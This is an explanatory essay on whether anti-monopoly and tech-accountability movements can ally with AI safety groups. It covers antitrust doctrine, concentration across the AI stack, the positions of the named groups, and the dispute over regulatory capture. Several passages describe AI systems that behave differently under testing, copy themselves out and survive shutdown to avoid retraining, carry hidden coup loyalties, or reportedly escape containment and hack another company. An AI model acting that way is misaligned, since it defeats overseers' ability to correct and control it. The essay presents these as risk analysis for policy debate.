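# Anti-monopoly and Big Tech accountability movements as allies of AI safety

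## The movements and what each wants

The anti-monopoly movement is a network of lawyers, researchers and campaigners who want the law to limit concentrated private power. The accountability groups that work alongside it are consumer, child-safety and platform-critic organisations that try to make technology companies answer for harm. AI safety groups are separate, mostly younger organisations that mainly aim to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. All of them distrust the companies that build advanced AI, though for different reasons, and some have campaigned for the same American AI laws. Whether that makes them allies depends on what each wants and on what "ally" means.

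### Antitrust law and the anti-monopoly movement

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, has three main parts. It forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and a pact among AI companies to slow down would have to comply with this rule. It also forbids monopolisation, which means a dominant company may not use its position to shut competitors out, although dominance alone is legal. Finally, it lets authorities block mergers that threaten to reduce competition substantially. In the United States, the rules on agreements and monopolisation come from the Sherman Act of 1890, and the merger rule comes from the Clayton Act of 1914. The European Union and Britain have close equivalents, with "abuse of dominance" in place of monopolisation.

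American lawyers disagree about what antitrust law is for. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork popularised in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under this standard, judges ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or less innovation. If it does not, the company's size alone is no reason to intervene. The older view, associated with the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, is that private power is a harm in itself. On this view, a company that controls something others cannot do without can dictate terms to them and put pressure on elected governments.

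A lawyer bound to the consumer welfare standard would struggle to make a case against a company whose chatbot is free and improves every few months. A follower of Brandeis would still ask how many people now get their news and advice through that company, and what it could do with that position. Defenders of the consumer standard reply that it at least gives judges something to measure, whereas "too much power" has no obvious threshold. That seems a fair worry about courts, but it has less force against rules that legislators write in advance, which much of the movement wants. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) define antimonopoly tools as policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopoly. They count antitrust law as only one of these tools, and they expect rules set beforehand to work better on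 AI than lawsuits brought afterwards.

The Open Markets Institute has argued the older view for longer than most. Its staff spent eight years as a programme inside New America, a Washington think tank, before becoming independent in September 2017. They publish research and journalism, file court briefs and lobby for new laws. In *Submission from Sally Hubbard and Antitrust Expert Coalition*, Hubbard told a House subcommittee on the institute's behalf that anti-monopoly law protects democracy and fundamental liberties as well as prosperity. Lynn, the institute's executive director, said in the Senate that Americans were relearning how to use "the sword of antimonopoly".

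The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (November 2023) argues that a handful of large companies have used their existing monopolies to position themselves to control AI as well. Its proposals include regulating cloud computing as a public utility and reversing the investments and partnerships that give large platforms a hold over AI development. The harms it lists are mostly familiar from the fight over social media: misinformation, the decline of journalism, surveillance advertising, addiction, and the exploitation of workers. The listed harm closest to a catastrophe is the threat that extreme concentration poses to resilience and security.

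The American Economic Liberties Project followed in February 2020, with the stated purpose of turning the movement's intellectual victories into policy. It takes no corporate money. Several of its people come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, including Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, and Hannah Garden-Monheit, who ran the FTC's policy planning office. It works on AI partly through older cases. In August 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to strengthen the remedies in the government's monopoly case against Google, arguing that the rapid rise of Gemini, Google's AI model, proved the existing ones too weak.

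### The AI stack

People in this movement tend to speak of the AI stack, the layers AI is built from, rather than a single AI market. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the stack into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke is using an application, which calls on a model (GPT-4 at the time). The model runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which uses chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

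The AI supply chain is most concentrated at the hardware level. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet photolithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only maker of the photolithography machines chip factories need, but Nikon and Canon still sell older kinds. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips for phones and cars as well as for AI. In chip design, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing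 power, finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity.

Three companies lead the cloud layer. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Amazon lost three points over the year and Google gained three, so share shifted mostly among the leaders. The market had doubled in eight quarters. Two companies entered the top ten for the first time: SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with 2%.

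Synergy's figures measure spending on all cloud services. Epoch AI counts AI chips directly, and by that measure ownership is more concentrated and becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count misses some chips, so the exact percentages are slightly uncertain.

The upper layers are more open. In 2025 Sitaraman described the model layer as "more competitive", with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic leading firms such as France's Mistral, and thought applications competitive for the time being. The concerns are about what control of the lower layers allows, and they do not depend on AI being dangerous in itself. A company that rents out computing power and also sells its own models can favour those models over the ones its customers build. Narechania and Sitaraman add dangers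 that have little to do with price. If war or a natural disaster shuts down one manufacturer, every layer above it stalls. A few very rich companies also gain influence over public information and politics. Narechania and Sitaraman suspect that bias and invasions of privacy, which people usually discuss as faults of the technology, come partly from the structure of the market.

According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. This may change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. For now, the largest owners of computing power and the frontier developers are overlapping groups, with Google in both. This complicates any joint campaign, because a law aimed at cloud owners could leave Anthropic mostly unaffected, and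 a law aimed at frontier developers could leave Oracle mostly unaffected.

### Consumer groups and platform critics

Public Citizen, founded in 1971, is the oldest organisation in this account and campaigns on issues ranging from drug prices to election spending. Its size is unclear. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) told a House committee in December that it had more than one million members and supporters, but Public Citizen (2026) put the number at 500,000 in a release the following month.

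Branch, Public Citizen's Big Tech Accountability Advocate, told the committee that the harms of AI "are no longer speculative", citing deepfakes in elections, sexual abuse imagery of children, automated discrimination, surveillance at work and fraud. Public Citizen wants Congress to set minimum federal protections and leave states free to go further. It therefore opposes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and Branch pointed to the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Public Citizen also drafts bills, including a model law that would bar under-18s from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners.

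The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies AI more closely than the other critics do and works mainly through policy research. It wants to turn AI away from commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies, and a lack of public accountability. Its leaders advised the FTC on AI in 2021, and it too refuses corporate money. It agrees with the anti-monopoly groups on market structure. Its *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* blames mergers, acquisitions and "inflated circular spending deals" for consolidating power at every layer.

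The AI Now Institute disagrees with AI safety groups about the technology itself. Its report *Artificial Power* argues that AI as the industry builds it disempowers people and undermines their security whether or not it works well, and adds that "it often doesn't". People who fear losing control of AI expect instead that the systems will work very well, but at something nobody intended.

### AI safety groups and catastrophic risk

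The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research, trains researchers and advocates safety standards. Outside the field it is best known for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, which calls for the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed, including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of three AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also signed, whereas antitrust campaigners do not usually collect signatures from the heads of the companies they want to restrain.

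Encode is a small advocacy team. Its *Our values and priorities* puts preventing catastrophe first. The other two priorities, keeping children safe online and preventing extreme concentration of power, would fit any of the groups above. Encode sponsored California's SB 53 and helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which regulate frontier developers. It accepts no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

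Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The two routes to it call for different defences.

In a misuse case, the intent comes from a person. For example, someone with some laboratory training wants to start an epidemic but lacks a specialist's knowledge. A model provides that knowledge and helps the person get past each failed attempt. The model has done exactly what its user asked, and the failure lies with whoever made that help available.

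People can lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company sets an AI system to write and test software with little supervision. Its training rewarded high scores, and it learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. The system is capable enough to predict that they would retrain it if they noticed. So it behaves well in tests, copies itself to computers outside the company, and keeps running there after the developers switch off the original. If enough of the economy already depends on such systems, people may be unable to regain control.

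Lawmakers have begun to write both routes into law, at a lower threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to a California State Senate summary, examples include weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the act creates no new liability for harm.

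A consumer advocate can treat AI misuse as an ordinary product safety problem, with a company, a product and victims who can sue. Loss of control over AI is harder to treat this way, because by the time there are victims, a lawsuit may not help anyone.

### What "ally" can mean

People use "alliance" to mean that two groups agree on what the problem is, back the same bill, or trust each other enough to plan together. Evidence that two groups do one of these is often weak evidence that they do another.

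In May 2023 Public Citizen (2023) warned that AI companies knew the risks but were in an arms race in which "each believes themselves unable to slow down". Many AI safety researchers share this diagnosis of what causes the harm. Public Citizen's remedy was a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until regulation was in place. But a ban on deployment might not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the system in the loss-of-control case above never went on sale. Encode, by contrast, treated transparency about internal use as an essential part of SB 53.

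Groups can back the same bill without sharing the same reasons. The Tech Oversight Project, an accountability group that also campaigns on children's safety online, supported the RAISE Act throughout the 2025 session, as did Encode. Groups can also press the same officials separately. When OpenAI restructured its business, Public Citizen wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, while Encode filed a court brief and co-led a separate campaign.

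Allies' trust in each other is tested when they have to make concessions. By Encode's account, industry lobbied during the SB 53 negotiations to remove a requirement for third-party audits. The bill passed without it, and Encode then lobbied successfully for audits in Illinois. A partner that had only endorsed the California bill would have learned of such a concession afterwards, while one involved in the planning would have helped decide whether to make it. To decide together, each partner has to tell the other what it would concede and trust that neither will settle early with the companies. Public endorsements are very weak evidence of that trust.

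People who have thought about such an alliance hold four main positions. Some think corporate power causes both everyday and catastrophic harm, so the two camps already have the same opponent. Others think talk of catastrophe helps the leading companies, a view the AI Now Institute has promoted under the title "How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business". A third group argues that competition between AI companies is itself the danger, because racing companies cut corners on safety, and that breaking up the leaders could make the race worse. A fourth group sees conservative populists, who oppose large technology companies in the name of families, workers and national self-rule, as a base of support for AI safety laws.

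## Corporate power as a shared cause of harm

The best argument for an alliance is that the same corporate power causes both the harms consumer advocates already see and the harms AI safety groups fear. If so, the two sides can disagree about which harm matters more and still want to restrain the same companies. According to this argument, market power gives companies the money to race to build advanced AI and to buy political influence. That influence weakens outside scrutiny, and many people end up depending on a few systems that outsiders have not properly checked.

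### The anti-monopoly version

The Open Markets Institute has set out most of this chain. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, by its European director (von Thun, 2023), argues that very few companies have the cloud capacity, chips, data and staff to train a frontier model, so a developer without them has to make a deal with a company that has them. In September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in return for a minority stake and privileged access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips. Microsoft had a similar $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. Von Thun compares these deals to an insurance policy, because the large company keeps its position even if its own models fail. Profits from older monopolies therefore help pay for the AI race, though OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised a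 lot from investment funds.

Von Thun expects the largest companies to use this economic power to gain influence over regulators, partly because legislators defer to their expertise. SB 53 gives this some support, since the bill lost its audit requirement after industry lobbying. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) also cites the political capital of AI labs as a reason to doubt that regulation alone will work. Companies can lobby without a monopoly, but market power gives them an advantage, mostly through more money and the standing of a supplier the government already relies on.

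A company with enough influence can keep audits out of the law, and a large enough technical lead may make audits ineffective even where the law requires them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if one project is far ahead of everyone else, no outsider will have the expertise to audit it. The report also cites an experiment by Marks and others in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that could see the training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. So a company that decides what auditors may see has a good deal of control over what they find.

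Finally, concentrated corporate power makes societies dependent on a few companies. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) warned the White House that government services, health care and finance increasingly rely on a handful of suppliers, which leaves whole societies open to attack. Von Thun lists possible failures ranging from server outages to "algorithms gone rogue". *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, adds that concentrated power does most harm when people cannot understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate terms or switch providers.

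Not everyone accepts that AI markets are this closed. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the structure of these markets creates significant risks for competition, but large language models have kept improving while prices have fallen. Goldstein and Salib (2026), legal and philosophical scholars with ties to the Center for AI Safety, argue that a bit of market power in AI might even be good, so some people in AI safety may not share the anti-monopoly movement's basic complaint. Still, the argument's steps about influence and dependence do not require high prices, because four companies could compete fiercely and still leave every hospital reliant on one of four models.

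The Open Markets Institute mostly links corporate power to the familiar harms of social media. Von Thun calls extinction a "far-off, improbable" risk that companies use to distract policymakers. When the institute published a joint report with Mozilla, he also warned that monopoly lock-in could damage safety and resilience for decades. Courts could still break up the companies in that case, and voters could still elect people willing to try. In the AI safety version of the argument, AI could take away those means of correction.

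### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. An argument that it leads to one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. This is a sensible test, and the AI safety arguments are mostly about these two points.

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI systems that did those jobs might not refuse. A head of state could openly replace staff with systems that obey one person, a trait they call singular loyalty.

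AI systems could also be secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. Suppose AI systems do most of the company's research, and the chief executive tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to its successors. Eventually an army buys robots that pass every security test but later side with the chief executive in a coup. Davidson and colleagues conceded in 2025 that existing AI deception was basic and easy to discover, so this scenario depends on hidden loyalties becoming much harder to find.

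Their remaining risk factor, exclusive access to powerful AI, is the most closely tied to market structure. Frontier AI has features of a natural monopoly, because it costs a huge amount to develop and little to supply to one more customer. Automated research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company four months ahead would then have a lead roughly as large as ChatGPT's over GPT-2. The report also acknowledges contrary evidence that more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

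A company that kept a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the economy for long enough to buy most of a country's resources. Davidson and colleagues mention this path only in a footnote, but it is probably the closest to an antitrust lawyer's concerns. The company might never need to break the law, yet it would hold the kind of private power that followers of Brandeis have long feared.

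The movements also share a concern about whose interests an AI system serves. In June 2026 the Open Markets Institute published Hubbard's report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, on the danger that agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) will exploit their users. An agent that steers a shopper towards its maker's products has the same fault as a robot that obeys a distant executive, though the stakes are very different. But heads of state and military officials, as well as companies, could carry out a coup, so moving control from a company to the state would not remove the risk. Davidson and colleagues think a single government-run AI project would increase it.

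*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which nobody has to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Around 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxes, soldiers and willing officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become less responsive to them.

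If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. Wages would shrink, and people would lose influence as customers, strikers and taxpayers. Companies would use their growing income to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would raise their income further. Citizens might get the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to secure basic necessities, perhaps irreversibly.

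This account includes the anti-monopoly movement's link between wealth and political influence, but competition drives the process and no company has to intend the result. Restraining one company would leave the others under the same pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress since then has been fast enough that this assumption seems safer than the argument's other one, that governments and voters would fail to respond over years of visible decline. The coup argument explains more clearly why correction fails, since the people who might have refused orders are gone, but it requires more capable AI and someone willing to use it for a coup.

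### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks, including power centralisation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030.

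These were the five most severe risks if governments and organisations took no further measures specific to AI:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
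| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The differences in severity are too small to mean much. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts also thought this risk would be hard to reduce. If governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 11% for power centralisation and 7% for competitive dynamics.

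The 18% estimate covers outcomes less severe than a coup. The survey's definition of power centralisation included unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, and a financial loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. An expert could therefore give a high figure while expecting nothing worse than a monopoly that causes large financial losses. Some experts put themselves forward, so the panel may also have leaned towards people who worry about AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

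Even so, the study gives the alliance some support. People who study AI risk ranked concentrated power alongside weapons, so it is hard to dismiss as a concern borrowed from antitrust. Saeri and colleagues also conclude that problems arising from market structure need competition policy, labour protection and governance, and that AI developers' safety teams cannot solve them.

### The same companies, whatever the harm

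In 2023, some supporters of AI safety made a more political argument that does not require ranking the harms. They argued that a few companies are imposing harm on people who never agreed to it, whether that means bad decisions, bias and misinformation from unreliable, oversold chatbots or a risk of catastrophe from systems close to surpassing humans. In either case, campaigners would want more public scrutiny, less hype and limits on what the companies may build, and could pursue these goals through competition law, copyright suits and liability claims.

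A shared cause is a good reason to cooperate on particular campaigns, but the size of the harm still matters. If AI is merely flawed, its benefits may outweigh its harms, and the sensible response would be to fix the worst uses. Someone who expects a catastrophe may want to stop the research altogether. Both sides could demand safety testing but disagree about what to test for. Supporters of the argument reply that nobody is proposing a merger, and that each group can keep its own priorities while working together on shared goals.

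Vincent and colleagues propose a concrete goal that both movements could share. They want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain collectively over the use of their work in AI, and they ask AI safety advocates to campaign for this. These groups could demand payment, reports on how companies use their data, and limits on what companies build with it. The Open Markets Institute likewise wants companies to get creators' consent before training on their work. But these measures may not give creators much leverage. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies now compete less to collect data than to build virtual environments where models learn by doing, and a newspaper cannot withhold those environments.

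### When breaking up a company spreads the danger

Harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Suppose one company owns the world's most capable model, which could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards were removed, and a court splits that company into three competing firms. After an oil company is broken up, each refinery still has a single owner. But a trained model is a file, so all three new firms could have a copy.

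The split would reduce some of the dangers above. No single executive would have exclusive access, the army could buy from more than one supplier, and each firm could check the others' systems for hidden loyalties. But it could also make misuse more likely, because thieves would have three targets and the model would be only as safe as its most careless owner kept it. Davidson and colleagues oppose centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, though they grant that centralisation could reduce racing and make models harder to steal.

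Not every break-up has this effect. Forcing a company to sell its cloud business, as the Open Markets Institute proposes, need not create new copies of its models. The institute also supports open-source AI, and wants developers to publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That is harder to reconcile with fears of misuse, because anyone could then download a dangerous model and train away its safeguards, and nobody could recall it. An anti-monopoly campaigner can fairly answer that keeping the weights secret leaves the model's owner with the power that worries both movements.

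Davidson and colleagues try to avoid this by setting different access rules for different capabilities. They would share help with general strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people defending critical systems, and keep weapons research from the public while several government bodies oversee it. They also recommend independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and buying military AI from several suppliers. These measures limit what one company can do without giving its most dangerous models to everyone else, so a joint campaign for them would be easier than one for breaking up the model developers.

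## The charge that catastrophe warnings serve leading companies

Some of the AI companies' harshest critics would refuse to join such a campaign because they think talk of catastrophe helps the companies. They often treat three charges as one: that the warnings advertise the product, draw attention away from harms already happening, and lead to rules only the richest companies can afford. If the critics are right, a consumer group that repeats the warnings strengthens the companies it wants to restrain. But each charge needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

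### Warnings as advertising

When the head of an AI company says its technology might destroy humanity, an investor may mostly hear that the technology is extremely powerful. The AI Now Institute made this argument in a 2025 chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Companies tell investors that AGI is close, and investors pay for more chips and data centres. People who warn about AGI also treat it as close, which supports the companies' pitch. The institute says these people have "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development as anything", and calls this a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to warn people off something makes them more interested in it.

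This argument can apply even to sincere warnings from independent scientists, so it covers AI safety groups as well as executives. Other critics are more suspicious of where the warnings come from. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

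It is hard to measure how much investment the warnings bring in, and some evidence counts against the charge. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both softened their predictions of mass job losses as their companies prepared to go public. They would have had little reason to do this if they thought every kind of fear was good for business. However, Amodei's warnings about weapons and loss of control became more urgent over the same period.

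Warnings can also reduce political support for the companies. David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, opposes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of the leading AI companies. Sacks blamed the bill's appeal on AI executives who had hyped the risks without explaining the benefits, according to Fortune (2026).

The AI Now Institute also argued that the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This part of the argument looks much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according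 to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Pausing training is expensive, so this was probably not a way to advertise.

### Warnings as a distraction

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the case for existential risk "an ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in very few hands. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that ever since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

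The distraction can also make present harms worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Someone who believes a system is nearly superhuman is also more likely to accept its wrong answers.

Not every critic who makes this charge dismisses catastrophic risk. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions, hopeful or fearful, get in the way of governing AI well. It was written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions. Khlaaf likewise separates real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and recommends established methods of risk assessment, as the AI Now Institute (2026) noted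 in November. AI safety groups could work with her on testing standards without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

Public Citizen is a counterexample to the charge's assumption that people who worry about catastrophe will do less about everything else. It campaigns on deepfakes and AI companions, and in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (July 2026) it also asked for an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. An AI system breaking into a company's computers is both a present harm and evidence about loss of control, so work on present harms is harder to separate from work on catastrophe than it was in 2023.

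Still, the charge is fair when a company chooses which dangers the law should cover. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The narrow list makes the power harder for officials to abuse, but it also means they could not block a model for discriminating against job applicants or encouraging a teenager to self-harm. A consumer group would have good reason to ask for separate rules on those harms before supporting the proposal.

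### Warnings as a route to favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules or regulators meant to restrain them to serve their own interests. In October 2025, while he was still in the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

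In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, describes how catastrophe warnings might serve leading companies. Amodei wants independent tests before a model's release, but Miller says only companies with "deep pockets" could afford them, and a ten-person start-up could not staff the compliance work. He argues that restrictions on open-source models would remove the cheap alternative, so businesses would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process for generics that is so expensive that none reach the market.

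The start-up is a poor example because Amodei's tests would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and few ten-person companies could pay for that much. A better example would be a well-funded challenger whose next model exceeds that amount. It would face the same tests as Anthropic with less revenue and a smaller safety team, just as it was becoming a serious rival.

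Sacks and Amodei argued about this in August 2026. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the capture charge, and Amodei replied on X on 15 August.

Amodei rejected the choice between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution without regulation. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has a revenue threshold of $500 million. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he said it was complete for companies below the threshold, since smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models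 than for weaker ones, and a slowdown that applies only to the very best models and lets everyone else catch up. He argued that all of this would hurt Anthropic's own business.

He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the technology itself, because better models need more computing power. He thought open models help only a little, because they shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

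Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that waiting for approval would delay models while China's developers carried on. He added that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks's side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. Big chains probably find San Francisco's food safety and labour rules easier to follow than smaller restaurants do, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is good evidence that safety rules don't always destroy competition. But opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier AI developer, and the frontier AI market has much less competition to lose because it has so few leading companies.

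### The same suspicion, opposite remedies

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their open letter asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to "capable defensive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

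Public Citizen's J.B. Branch answered the same day in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. He accused the companies of fighting regulation and then crying for help when "the dangers they helped create" arrive. He said they were spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards while their "PR machine" worked overtime. He argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it was also "serious enough to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability".

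Branch complained that the companies wanted public money to deal with the danger without taking on any duties in return. He did not call the danger imaginary, which makes Public Citizen a much easier partner for AI safety groups than a critic who thinks the threat is marketing.

Branch also accuses the companies of lobbying against regulation, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of lobbying for it. They are describing different parts of the industry. Amodei said in his August post that, six months earlier, most AI companies had still been pushing for federal law to override all state AI rules. Branch named Anthropic too, but his account fits those companies better, since Anthropic had backed SB 53.

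Left and right differ just as much on remedies. Public Citizen wants Congress to set legally binding standards. Miller wants small developers to be free of such burdens, and the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* praises the Trump administration's original "light-touch" approach. An anti-monopoly campaigner could agree with Sacks that AI is too powerful to centralise, but would then want limits on the companies that have already centralised it. The two sides might jointly oppose a bill that a company had written for itself, but they would struggle to agree on a replacement.

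### What a company's interest proves

A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Smoke alarm makers gain when people fear fires, but house fires are a real danger. A company's interest is a reason to give its word less weight and to seek the views of people who do not share that interest.

Many people who warn of catastrophe have no AI company to promote. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". In August Sanders (2026) told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were losing control of their technology,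 "with potentially cataclysmic results". His ownership bill makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote their companies. These examples rebut the claim that the industry invented the danger, but not the AI Now Institute's claim that even sincere warnings help the industry. It is also fair to ask who funds AI safety advocacy.

The critics also have interests of their own. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models, when he told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. Discounting everyone with a stake would leave few people in the debate, so checking who gains from each proposed rule is more useful.

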